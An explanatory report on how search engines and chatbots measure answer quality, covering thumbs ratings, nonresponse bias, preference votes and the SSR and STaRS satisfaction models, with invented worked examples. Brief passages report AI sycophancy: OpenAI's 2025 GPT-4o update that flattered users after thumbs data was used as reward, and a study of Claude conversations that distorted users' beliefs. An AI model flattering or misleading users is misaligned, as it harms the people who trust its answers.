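Google has presented a rise in searching as good news. In the August 2025 post defending AI Overviews, Reid wrote that people were "happier with the experience" and were searching more than ever as they discovered what Search could do. This is plausible, because people will probably ask a tool more questions if it can answer ones it couldn't before.

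But people also search more when they have to try several times. The number of queries a person makes is

$$\text{queries} = \text{needs} \times \text{queries per need}$$

and an increase in either one raises the total. In this invented example, a person's monthly searches rise by the same amount for opposite reasons:

| | Needs | Queries per need | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 40 | 1.5 | 60 |
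| Answers improve and she brings more questions | 60 | 1.2 | 72 |
| Answers get worse and she has to try again | 40 | 1.8 | 72 |

To tell the last two rows apart, an engineer would have to group queries by need, using something like the 2013 reformulation classifier. The grouping would contain errors, especially where a curious searcher moves gradually from one question to another, but it would still be much more informative than the total.

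Agarwal and Sen tested whether overviews increase searching at all. They compared 713 people in the two main groups who had stayed active for the full two weeks. Those who saw overviews made an average of 98.06 searches each, and those whose overviews were hidden made 5.05 fewer. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference varies by chance, was 8.57. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of hiding overviews is therefore

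$$-5.05 \pm 1.96 \times 8.57 \approx -21.8 \text{ to } +11.7$$

The researchers concluded that overviews don't meaningfully change how often people search, but the interval is too wide to support that. It ranges from overviews increasing searches by about 29% (hiding them removed about 22 searches per person) to overviews reducing searches by about 11% (hiding them added about 12). The best single estimate is that overviews increased searches by about 5%.

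The experiment is therefore compatible with Reid's claim and with its opposite. It doesn't rule out the increase of about a fifth needed to offset the lost clicks, since this would appear as a difference of about 16 searches, which is within the interval. It does count against very large effects. If overviews had increased searching by half, the people without them would have made about 33 fewer searches each, which is well outside the interval.

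The estimate is imprecise because some people search far more than others. The study would have needed about 16,000 people, instead of 713, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five searches. Google could easily run an experiment of that size. The experiment would also need to last longer than two weeks, because people may take months to discover that they can ask new kinds of questions. Google would also need to report the number of needs, or at least the share of queries that were reformulations, because the total number of searches alone wouldn't show whether people were satisfied.

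### Corrections and silence

For engineers who want to find wrong answers, an explicit correction is probably the most useful thing a searcher can type. It identifies the disputed claim and often includes the searcher's preferred replacement. But the searcher has to notice the error and care enough to correct it instead of leaving.

Suppose people can reply to the invented search engine from the start, which gave 1,800 correct answers and 200 wrong ones. Six of the people with wrong answers (3%) correct the model, as do nine of the people with right answers (0.5%), perhaps because they remember a higher temperature from an old cookbook. A correction is therefore six times as common after a wrong answer. It lowers the odds that the answer was correct from 9:1 to 1.5:1, a much larger change than a quick reformulation produced in the same example.

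Even so, nine of the 15 corrections are mistaken. If the company trained its model to accept every correction, it would fix six answers and make nine correct ones wrong. The company would do better to use corrections to decide which answers to check. A person who checked those 15 answers would find an error in 40% of them, compared with 10% of answers chosen at random.

The other 194 wrong answers received no correction. Of the answers nobody corrected, 90.2% are right, compared with 90% of all answers, so the absence of a correction is almost no evidence that an answer is right.

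The errors that people correct are also unlikely to be typical. Searchers can correct an answer straight away only if they already have some idea of the truth, and people often search because they have none. Corrections will therefore tend to come from people who knew enough to be in less danger from the mistake. A cook who doesn't know that chicken should reach 165°F may believe an answer of 145°F and then ask how long the chicken should rest. Because she has moved on to a new topic, the usual interpretation would count her first search as a success.

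## Thumbs, ratings and surveys

An engineer who can't tell from the log what a searcher thought of an answer can ask her. Search companies put thumbs on answers, show pop-up questionnaires and send surveys after a period of use:

| | When she sees it | What it asks | What her reply covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Whenever an answer appears | Good or bad? (often without words) | This answer, or perhaps the whole feature |
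| Pop-up rating | When the engine chooses, next to an answer | How satisfied are you with this answer, and why? | This answer |
| Survey | After days or weeks of use | How satisfied are you with the search engine? | Everything she remembers |

None of these asks whether the answer was true, and most searchers couldn't say.

### What people think they are rating

For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected feedback, most often with thumbs. Nearly all of those 32 asked about bad answers, but some asked about good ones in less detail or not at all. The researchers, two of whom work for eBay, then tested their own feedback form on 13 eBay users.

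Even when the screen showed a single generated item, participants disagreed about whether the thumbs were for that item or for the whole feature. A thumbs-down on a results page could therefore come from someone who found a mistake in the overview or from someone who doesn't want overviews at all.

Participants readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. When the problem seemed more serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, some looked for a way to report it instead. Thumbs data may therefore undercount the worst answers.

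Everyone in the eBay test noticed thumbs below the generated text, but Frik and colleagues warn that thumbs there may get fewer votes if people don't scroll that far. This could affect Google, which puts its thumbs at the bottom of overviews that most readers don't finish.

A pop-up can avoid some of this confusion by stating what is being rated. The one in Wang and colleagues' commercial data appeared under the overview with the words "Feedback about your satisfaction with AI overview". It included a list of complaints, and satisfied people could tick reasons such as "Comprehensive" and "Trustworthy". The company collected 6,589 ratings from about 5,400 people this way, and the researchers used them to train and test models that predict satisfaction.

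Preset reasons make complaints easy to sort but can blur the distinction an engineer needs most. When people gave a thumbs-down to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released to the public in 2022, one of the reasons they could choose was "Nonsensical / Incorrect". A count of those complaints therefore mixes gibberish with plausible falsehoods. Some of the eBay staff who reviewed existing forms for Frik and colleagues also found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", and searchers in a hurry will probably have the same trouble.

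### How many people respond

Google doesn't appear to have published a response rate for the thumbs on its overviews, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many people ignored the pop-up. The best figures come from other products. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers 372 users of the coding assistant Cider Chat over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of its roughly 36,000 turns, or about one rating for every two people. BlenderBot's users gave feedback more readily, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) describes a competition for voice assistants in which users could score each conversation as a whole.

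| | Share of messages with a rating | Share of conversations with a rating | Share of users who gave any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cider Chat | 0.6% | 2% | – |
| BlenderBot 3 | 4.8% | 19% | 31% |
| Voice assistants | – | under 50% | – |

The voice assistants' scores were hard to interpret despite the higher rate, because they didn't correlate with the praise and complaints people voiced during the conversation.

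People report rating answers much more often. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users. About 400 said they had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and just over half of those said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. Someone who rates one answer per visit could say this truthfully and still leave most answers unrated. People who agree to fill in a survey about feedback are also probably more likely than most to rate answers.

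### Nonresponse bias

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when the people who reply have different opinions from the people who don't. If a share $s$ of searchers are satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied searchers vote at rates $r_s$ and $r_d$, the share of votes that are positive is

$$\frac{s\,r_s}{s\,r_s + (1-s)\,r_d}$$

If 80% of searchers are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied searchers vote compared with 3% of dissatisfied ones, only 57% of the votes will be positive. The figure would be the same with ten times as many searchers, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not bias.

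The size and direction of the bias depend on how the company asks for feedback. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) notes that satisfied and dissatisfied people click a feedback button more often than people with no strong opinion. Asking directly gets responses from some people who would never have clicked, but it annoys others. A company that replaced its thumbs buttons with a pop-up could therefore see its score change even if its search answers stayed the same.

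Attitudes to AI may also affect who replies. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel made up of humans and AI systems. Those who said they probably would had a more positive attitude to AI, averaging 3.63 compared with 3.13 among the unwilling. They were also more often male and politically further to the right. The study measured only stated willingness, and joining a panel is a bigger commitment than pressing a thumb button. If the same pattern holds for overviews, it would push the score up, while the angry voters in the example above push it down.

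An A/B test removes some of the problem. If the same kinds of people vote in both groups, the bias is similar in both, and the comparison may still show which version satisfies users more. The comparison can mislead if the new version changes who votes, for example because its answers are so long that only enthusiasts reach the thumbs buttons.

Comparisons over time are even less reliable. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. These conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from a change in who gave feedback. For example, as models improve, people may send fewer complaints about basic failures,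 so other conversations make up a larger share of the ratings.

A search company can check for the bias because it has logs of the people who didn't vote. It can compare their clicks and reformulations with those of voters, or pay a random sample of the nonvoters to answer the question. Most of Agarwal and Sen's paid participants answered the survey, but they had already agreed to take part in a study.

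### A million answers

Suppose a search engine shows 1,000,000 answers, of which 10% are wrong. Users give a thumbs-up to 1% of correct answers and 0.9% of wrong ones, and a thumbs-down to 0.2% of correct answers and 0.5% of wrong ones. These numbers are invented, though the voting rates fall between those of the coding assistant and BlenderBot.

| | All answers | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | No vote |
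|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 889,200 |
| Wrong | 100,000 | 900 | 500 | 98,600 |
| Share wrong | 10% | 9.1% | 22% | 10% |

A thumbs-up has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so it raises the odds that an answer is correct only from 9:1 to 10:1. A thumbs-down has a ratio of 0.4 and lowers the odds from 9:1 to 3.6:1, which makes it a useful warning, although 78% of the answers with a thumbs-down are correct. The greater problem is that only 500 wrong answers, or 0.5% of the total, got a thumbs-down, while the rest got a thumbs-up or no vote.

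The overall score also changes little when errors increase. Here 81% of votes are positive. If an update doubled the share of wrong answers to 20%, there would be 9,800 thumbs up and 2,600 thumbs down, and the score would fall to 79%. If the same update also gave the answers a friendlier tone, and this increased thumbs-up votes by 15%, the score would return to 81%. An engineer who watched only the score would not notice that the share of wrong answers had doubled.

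### What people reward besides truth

The friendlier tone is a hypothetical example, but there is evidence that people's votes track features other than accuracy. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a website where visitors ask a question, get answers from two anonymous language models that can search the web, and vote for the answer they prefer. In seven weeks, the researchers collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes.

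To see which features went with winning, they used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. With one added feature, it estimates the odds that answer A beats answer B as

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = (s_A - s_B) + \beta\,(x_A - x_B)$$

where $s$ is the general strength of each model, $x$ is the feature (such as the number of citations) on a normalized scale, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. For citations, $\beta$ was 0.209. Between two equally strong models, an advantage of one unit multiplies the odds by $e^{0.209}$, or 1.23, and turns an even contest into one of 55% to 45%.

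| Feature | $\beta$ | Chance of winning with a one-unit advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 0.334 | 58% |
| More citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| More claims with a citation that supports them | 0.29 | 57% |
| More claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.27 | 57% |

The last two rows come from about 800 conversations in which a language model compared each claim with the page cited for it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with winning.

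Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Longer answers tend to make more claims and so have more citations of every kind, and voters may have liked the extra detail without looking at the links. An experiment that added irrelevant links to an answer without changing its text would give a clearer result. The finding also concerns faithfulness, not correctness.

The votes weren't arbitrary. When three experts judged a sample of 100 contests, they agreed with the visitor 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some apparent prejudices may also be sensible. Answers that cited Wikipedia tended to lose, and the researchers suggest that its articles are often too broad for the question or out of date for recent news. The association between votes and length was less than half as strong for simple factual questions. Someone who wants the safe temperature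 for chicken may not want a long answer, but she still can't tell from the number of links whether 145°F or 165°F is correct.

The French government runs a similar website for comparing chatbots. According to *compar:IA* (2026), the paper describing it, confident wording, emojis and faster responses may win votes, and some people may vote without reading both answers.

On a real results page, the searcher sees only one overview, so she has less to compare it with. Wang and colleagues scored the overviews in their commercial data with several automatic measures and compared the scores with people's ratings. Measures of the overview's relevance to the query correlated with the ratings at 0.23 to 0.32, while measures of faithfulness correlated at only 0.03 to 0.08. The automatic measures make mistakes, which would weaken any correlation. Still, people can judge relevance by reading the overview,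 but they would have to open the sources to judge faithfulness.

People may even prefer answers that mislead them. Sharma and colleagues used software to find rated conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of what Claude told them. These had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Conversations in which users appeared to have acted against their own values had a lower share than average, and the researchers note that those users often expressed regret. The difference makes sense if people mark down a bad outcome only once they know about it. But the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more accurate reply.

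### When thumbs became a training target

A company can also train a model on thumbs votes, and any bias in the votes can then affect how the model writes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added thumbs data as an extra reward signal in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write responses that score well. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and probably amplified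 the shift towards sycophancy.

Before OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update, users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it, and most of the company's other tests looked good. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. Thumbs are among the metrics in its A/B tests, so the tests partly measured what the training had rewarded. In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

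### What complaints are good for

In the same account, OpenAI also defends the signal, saying that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". *BlenderBot 3* (2022) offers some support for this, reporting that paid reviewers agreed with 79% of users' thumbs-down votes and 70% of their thumbs-up votes. However, the reviewers judged whether messages were good, not whether they were true.

Like typed corrections, thumbs-down votes are most useful for choosing which answers to check. In the invented example, 500 of the 2,300 answers with a thumbs-down are wrong, compared with about 230 in a random sample of the same size.

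The advantage is greater for mistakes that nobody thought to look for. Suppose that 2,000 of the million answers are about chicken thighs and that all of them give the temperature for pork. A random check of 500 answers would include one of these on average and would have a 37% chance of including none. At the rates above, the 2,000 answers would receive ten thumbs-down votes. That is weak evidence of a problem, since 2,000 correct answers would receive about four. But if two of the ten people write "145 is for pork", an engineer who reads the comments knows what is wrong and which other answers to check.

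People need somewhere to write if they are to explain what was wrong with an answer. Most of Frik and colleagues' participants liked having a short list of reasons, and several thought a company was more likely to act on feedback that combined a ticked reason with a comment. But a label such as "Do you have any other feedback?" led some of them to think the text box was only for problems missing from the list. Someone who had already ticked "Inaccurate" might then leave the box empty, and the company wouldn't learn which part of the answer was wrong.

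## Models that estimate success from combined signals

Thumbs and surveys cover only the people who reply, so a company that wants an estimate for every search has to use behaviour. Two behaviours together can be much more informative than one. For example, a common measure of effort is the time to the first click. Dmitriev and Wu (2016), in *Measuring Metrics*, compared this with the time to the first *long* click, after which the person stays away from the search engine for at least 30 seconds. They tested both measures on past Bing experiments that a panel of experts had classed as good or bad for users. The long-click measure moved significantly in the right direction in three times as many experiments.

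Two systems described in 2026 combine many more signals. Microsoft's Session Success Rate (SSR), by Hwang and colleagues, estimates whether human judges would call a search successful. STaRS, by Wang and colleagues, estimates the rating the searcher would give the overview.

### Labels from recorded sessions

To get labels for SSR, Hwang and colleagues grouped sessions by device, session length and query frequency, then sampled at random within each group. They oversampled phone sessions and sessions with several queries because these are harder to interpret and an ordinary random sample would contain too few. Trained judges then examined the queries, clicks and reading times and watched a video of the whole session. Each query and each session received at least two judgements.

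| What the judges labelled | Number | Judged a success | Judged a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with a click | 5,009 | 4,684 (93.5%) | 325 (6.5%) |
| Abandoned queries | 1,895 | 1,008 (53.2%) | 887 (46.8%) |
| Whole sessions | 3,216 | 2,742 (85.3%) | 474 (14.7%) |

The sample contains too many difficult sessions for 53.2% to be a reliable estimate of the share of abandoned searches that succeed. Microsoft would first have to weight each group by its share of real traffic, which could raise or lower the figure. The extra sessions with several queries presumably add failures, while the extra phone sessions may add successes, since people on phones more often search for things they can read on the results page. The sample also covers results pages with all kinds of answers, so the figure doesn't apply specifically to generated answers.

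### From signals to a session score

The judges' videos are only for producing labels. In live traffic, SSR uses what the search engine can record for every search, and it applies separate rules to clicked and abandoned queries:

- After a click, SSR treats a long stay on the website as a sign of success, provided that the searcher did little scanning of the results page and didn't type a query that suggests she was struggling. A short stay followed by more struggling is a sign of failure.
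- After an abandonment, the signs of success are a meaningful amount of time on the results page, little deep scanning, no immediate scroll downwards and no struggling reformulation.

SSR always combines several of these signals. Forty seconds on the results page is evidence of success if the searcher then leaves, but much weaker evidence if she has scrolled through all the links and rephrased her query. This helps distinguish the absorbed reader from the confused one who spent just as long on the chicken overview, but only if the confused reader then tries to resolve her confusion, such as by rephrasing her query.

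The model predicts 1 for a successful query and 0 for an unsuccessful one. The score for session $s$ is the mean of its $n_s$ predictions:

$$SSR_s = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s}\hat{y}_{si}$$

In the kitchen search from the start of this report, the searcher left one page after twelve seconds, rephrased her query and then found what she wanted. The model would probably score her first query 0 and her second 1, for a session average of 0.5. Hwang and colleagues also tried counting a session as successful if any query succeeded, or if the last one did. Both rules would score this session 1, but they matched the judges less well than the average did. The average is also higher when a searcher succeeds sooner. If a better results page had answered her first query, the average would have risen from 0.5 to 1, while the other two scores would have stayed at 1.

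Averaging can also penalise an improvement. Suppose that someone's first query fails and her next two succeed, for a score of 0.67. The engine then improves its second answer to cover her third question too, so she doesn't need to ask it. Her score falls to 0.5, although she learned the same things with less work. Microsoft's engineers have to check a separate view of the data to distinguish a change in success from a change in the number of queries.

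A yes-or-no prediction is also crude. If someone reads an overview about job interviews and leaves with half of what she needed, the model has to count her search as either a success or a failure. *Beyond Success Rate* (Machmouchi, Awadallah and colleagues, 2017) argues that searching is more complex than this and proposes measuring its utility to the searcher instead.

### Agreement with the judges

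Hwang and colleagues tested the models on sessions that they had not used to build them:

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All queries, calling every one a success | 82.4% | 0.50 |
| All queries, SSR's query model | 81.0% | 0.75 |
| Abandoned queries, Microsoft's earlier rule | 45% | 0.45 |
| Abandoned queries, SSR | 68% | 0.68 |
| Sessions, calling every one a success | 85.3% | 0.50 |
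| Sessions, SSR | 89.0% | 0.68 |

Balanced accuracy is the better guide because successes are so much more common than failures. But the 0.75 for all queries is less impressive than it looks. The label counts show how well an engineer would do by calling every click a success and every abandonment a failure. She would be right about 4,684 of the 5,692 successful queries and 887 of the 1,212 unsuccessful ones, so her balanced accuracy would be

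$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{4684}{5692} + \frac{887}{1212}\right) \approx 0.78$$

which is slightly better than SSR's. Hwang and colleagues reject this rule as a baseline because it can't tell good clicks from bad ones or good abandonments from bad ones.

I think that's a fair defence for A/B tests of inline answers.

The click rule does well here because most clicks in the sample succeeded, but it fails when an inline answer turns successful clicks into successful abandonments. If a new answer moved ten successes from websites to the results page, the click rule would count ten new failures. SSR would count about two if it is equally accurate for good and bad abandonments, since its published figures would then imply that it correctly classifies very roughly 88% of successful clicks and 68% of successful abandonments.

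For inline answers, the most important figure is the 0.68 for abandoned queries, a large improvement on the earlier rule, which was worse than random guessing.

Most of the session model's mistakes are sessions that the judges considered failures but the model classifies as successes. Its accuracy of 89% and balanced accuracy of 0.68 are possible together only if it correctly classifies about 98% of successful sessions and 38% of unsuccessful ones.

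### How a five-point improvement shrinks

Misclassification also makes real improvements look smaller, which statisticians call attenuation. If the model recognises a share $h$ of successes and a share $f$ of failures, and the true success rate is $p$, the rate it predicts is

$$\hat{p} = hp + (1-f)(1-p)$$

When $p$ changes and the error rates stay fixed, the predicted rate changes by

$$\Delta\hat{p} = (h + f - 1)\,\Delta p = (2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1)\,\Delta p$$

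Suppose a better overview raises the success rate of abandoned queries by 5 points. At a balanced accuracy of 0.68, the metric rises by 5 × (2 × 0.68 − 1), or 1.8 points. An engineer who knows the accuracy can divide the measured change by 0.36 to recover the real effect. With the earlier rule, the multiplier would be −0.1, so the same improvement would have appeared as a drop of half a point.

The smaller effect is also harder to detect. The number of searches an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so this experiment would need about 7.7 times as many as it would with perfect labels. A large search engine usually has enough traffic for that.

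A change in the error rates is more serious, because no amount of traffic corrects it. In this invented example, four versions of a page differ in how often abandoned queries succeed and in how people behave:

| | True success rate | Successes recognised | Failures mistaken for successes | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old overview | 50% | 68% | 32% | 50.0% |
| Better overview, same reading habits | 55% | 68% | 32% | 51.8% |
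| Better overview that people scroll through to read | 55% | 60% | 32% | 47.4% |
| Confusing overview that holds people on the page | 50% | 68% | 40% | 54.0% |

SSR scores deep scanning negatively, so a good overview that requires scrolling can appear to make results worse. It scores time on the results page positively, so the confusing overview gets the highest score. Even a small drop in the share of successes recognised, from 68% to just under 65%, would erase the whole 1.8-point gain.

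Before interpreting each experiment's SSR result, Hwang and colleagues compare how often the required data are available in the two groups and check that the groups are the expected sizes. If a redesigned page stops recording what is on the screen for some users, these checks should reveal it, and the engineers then use other reformulation measures or established metrics.

The checks would not catch the problem in the table, where every search has complete data and only the relationship between behaviour and success has changed. Detecting it requires fresh labels, and Hwang and colleagues call for periodic reviews by human judges. They say their evidence is strongest for changes to ranking and presentation.

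### Sessions per User as a reference

SSR could agree with judges and still pick the worse version in an A/B test, so Hwang and colleagues compared it with Sessions per User, the average number of sessions each person has during the experiment.

Bing adopted this metric because more obvious ones had proved misleading. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave some Bing users very poor results but looked like a success on two metrics. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because users had to search again and the advertisements had become more useful relative to the results.

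Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three parts:

$$\text{queries} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users, so that number can't be used to measure satisfaction. Queries per session is hard to interpret because it can rise when people are struggling or fall when they have given up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise when satisfied people come back more often.

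The drawback of Sessions per User is that it hardly ever moves. Dmitriev and Wu point out that if people's need to search is constant, extra sessions have to come from a rival search engine, and few changes to a search engine can win many of those during a short experiment. Of the common metrics they tested, Sessions per User had the lowest score for agreement with the expert panel. Their scoring gives no credit when a metric doesn't move significantly.

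Hwang and colleagues restricted their comparison to 12 experiments in which Sessions per User had moved significantly:

| Type of change | SSR agreed | SSR inconclusive | SSR disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking or presentation | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 7 | 4 | 1 |

SSR moved significantly in eight of the experiments and agreed with Sessions per User in seven. If its direction were random, it would agree at least that often about 3.5% of the time, so there is probably a real connection. But nearly all the evidence comes from ranking and presentation changes. For the other changes, including broader changes to the interface and to advertising, SSR agreed with Sessions per User once and disagreed once.

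The reference metric can be wrong too. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) note in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that a company running thousands of experiments a year should expect hundreds of false positives for any one metric at the usual 5% threshold. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 experiments really affect Sessions per User and the test detects 40 of them. It will also flag about 48 of the other 950 by chance, so more than half of its significant results will be false. Either metric may therefore be wrong in the one case where the table shows them disagreeing.

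Sessions per User can also rise because of a harmful answer. Someone who undercooks chicken after following a wrong answer may search for food poisoning symptoms the next day, which counts as another session.

### More significant results

Across about 4,000 production experiments, SSR showed statistically significant changes about 2.5 times as often as Sessions per User did. This let Microsoft run more experiments with less traffic in each, and make decisions sooner.

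Chance can explain few of SSR's extra significant results. It should make any metric significant in about 5% of experiments. If Sessions per User reached at least that rate, SSR must have reached at least 12.5%, so most of SSR's significant results reflect real differences between the groups.

But a real difference in the metric does not always mean a difference in success. For example, the height of the overview in pixels would change significantly in almost every experiment that altered the layout, but it would be useless as a measure of satisfaction. Dmitriev and Wu found that metrics describing the search engine's own operation were quite sensitive but agreed poorly with the experts. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system and found that more sensitive metrics tended to follow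 the company's long-term goal less closely.

SSR is particularly weak here because its inputs include scrolling and screen time. A new layout can change both without helping anyone, as the confusing overview did in the invented example. The 4-point gain would be highly significant in a large experiment and would count towards the 2.5.

A stronger test would use experiments whose value to users is known from other evidence. Bing's expert panel considered user studies and written feedback as well as metrics, to avoid favouring existing metrics, but the process was slow and expensive. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) describes a cheaper score that rewards a metric's sensitivity only when the metric moves in the same direction as the long-term one.

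Engineers also need a policy for experiments where the two metrics disagree. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) proposes combining the estimated effects on both metrics, with more weight on the quick metric if the true effects on the two were closely correlated in past experiments. Microsoft takes a less formal approach, using SSR alongside its established metrics and having specialists review individual experiments with the team responsible.

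Two of those experiments show what SSR adds to click data. In one, a new ranking model improved the click metrics, but predicted good abandonment fell and SSR as a whole didn't change significantly. In the other, a change to the ranking weights made an older click metric worse, but predicted good abandonment rose. If the engineers had looked only at clicks, they would have had reason to launch the first change and reject the second. In both cases they decided to investigate and try again.

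Neither example establishes which signal was correct, and a fall in good abandonment isn't always a bad sign. Suppose 100 searches lead to 60 clicked queries, 24 good abandonments and 16 bad ones. If a more useful top link then attracts clicks from five searchers in each abandoning group, good abandonments fall to 19, but the five searchers who left that group may have got more from the link than they would have from the results page. An engineer has to look at both parts of the score together, which SSR allows.

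### STaRS and the searcher's own rating

SSR applies the same rules whatever the overview is about. Wang and colleagues wanted a model that could take the subject into account, so STaRS uses a language model that receives:

- the query and the full text of the overview
- how long the overview and the ordinary results were on the screen
- which results the searcher clicked, where they ranked and how long she stayed
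- the text of the results she saw or clicked
- her next query, if there was one

Because the model has the text of the clicked page, it can check whether the page supplied something the overview left out. That could help it interpret a four-minute visit to a cooking website, which dwell time alone can't explain.

The model first interprets each signal separately and marks it as positive, negative or neutral evidence of satisfaction. It then writes an overall explanation and predicts a rating from 1 to 5. For the chicken search, its notes might look like this invented example:

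| Signal | Interpretation | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The overview was on the screen for 14 seconds | She had time to read it | Positive |
| She spent eight seconds on a page that gives the same temperature | She was confirming the answer | Positive |
| She then searched for "chicken temperature just the number" | The overview was too long | Negative |

The instructions tell the model not to calculate the rating by adding up the marks, since one complaint may outweigh two minor good signs.

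Wang and colleagues used the 6,589 logged queries with pop-up ratings and the 554 laboratory queries from 31 participants. The laboratory set was too small for training, so they gave the instructions to a large existing model, DeepSeek-V3.2, for those queries. For the logs, they trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,271 queries and tested it on the other 1,318. No user appeared in both the training and test sets.

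They trained it by reinforcement learning. A reward for the rating alone would sometimes encourage bad reasoning, because a model can misread every signal and still guess the right number. They therefore used DeepSeek-V3.2 to produce reference marks for the signals:

1. The large model made five attempts at each training query, and the researchers kept only those that predicted the searcher's actual rating.
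2. They kept a mark if more than half of the remaining attempts agreed on it.
3. They dropped neutral marks, and any signal whose removal changed the large model's predicted rating by less than one point.

If $y$ is the searcher's rating, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $m$ is the share of reference marks that the small model matched, the reward for a properly formatted attempt is

$$R = 0.15\left(1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{4}\right) + 0.8\,m$$

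The marks affect the score much more than the predicted rating does. If the searcher gave a 2, an attempt that predicts 3 but matches every mark scores 0.91, while one that correctly predicts 2 but matches none scores 0.15. However, no searcher confirmed what her actions meant. The marks are a larger model's explanations of ratings it managed to predict, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human labels to check the marks against.

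The marks do seem to help. On the test queries, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.27 before training, 0.41 after training without the marks and 0.46 with them. The table compares this with other methods:

| Method | Correlation with ratings in the logs |
|---|---|
| Rule based on clicks and reformulation | 0.18 |
| Rule based on dwell time | 0.29 |
| Best method using only the query and overview | 0.37 |
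| Boosted trees | 0.41 |
| STaRS | 0.46 |

The boosted trees, a standard technique that combines many small decision trees, came fairly close to STaRS using numerical summaries of the same kinds of behaviour and a quality score for the overview. STaRS's advantage also depends on the language model. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B in the same way, its correlation was 0.39, slightly below that of the trees.

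A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ratings. STaRS was wrong by an average of 1.08 points on the five-point scale. It identified the exact rating 29% of the time, averaged over the five possible ratings, compared with 20% for guessing. It could still be useful for comparing large groups of searches, where individual errors may cancel out, but they wouldn't if its estimates were consistently too high or too low for a new style of overview. Wang and colleagues did not test it in A/B experiments.

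Behaviour and text both contributed. With the large untrained model, the correlation in the logs was 0.41 with all the inputs, 0.35 without behaviour and 0.36 without the overview's text. In the laboratory, the correlation was also 0.41 with all the inputs, but removing the overview's text reduced it much more, to 0.17.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the model's interpretations matched the reasons people had ticked in the pop-up, using GPT-5 to sort the interpretations into the same categories. STaRS recovered at least one of the person's reasons for 662 of the 1,318 queries, or 50.2%, compared with 40.1% for the version trained without marks. The 50% figure is hard to judge because people tended to tick one or two reasons from a short list, and the paper doesn't report how often a model would succeed by always guessing the most common ones.

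### Judged success and reported satisfaction

SSR's balanced accuracy of 0.68 and STaRS's correlation of 0.46 can't be ranked against each other, because the two systems predict different things:

| | SSR | STaRS |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | A judge's view of whether the search succeeded | The searcher's rating of the overview |
| Who supplied the labels | Trained judges watching recordings | Searchers who answered a pop-up, or laboratory participants |
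| What it covers | The whole session, including websites | The overview only |
| Does it use the overview's text? | No | Yes |
| Evidence from A/B tests | 12 compared with Sessions per User | None |

The same search can be a success under SSR and a failure under STaRS. If a searcher looking for the temperature gets a useless overview but finds the answer on the first website she opens, a judge would probably mark the session as successful, while she might give the overview one point out of five. An engineer needs SSR to learn whether people got what they came for and STaRS to improve the overview.

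Because of how their labels were collected, SSR can also learn the judges' misunderstandings, and STaRS may predict less well for people who ignore pop-ups.

Neither set records whether the overview was true. Suppose an update to an overview about cooking chicken changes only the temperature, from 165°F to 145°F, and people read it and leave as before. Every input to SSR stays the same, so its score can't change. STaRS receives the new text, and its language model may well detect that 145°F is too low. But if a searcher trusted the overview and gave it five points, STaRS gets the highest training reward for predicting five. Lowering the prediction to three because the answer was wrong would halve the reward for the rating.

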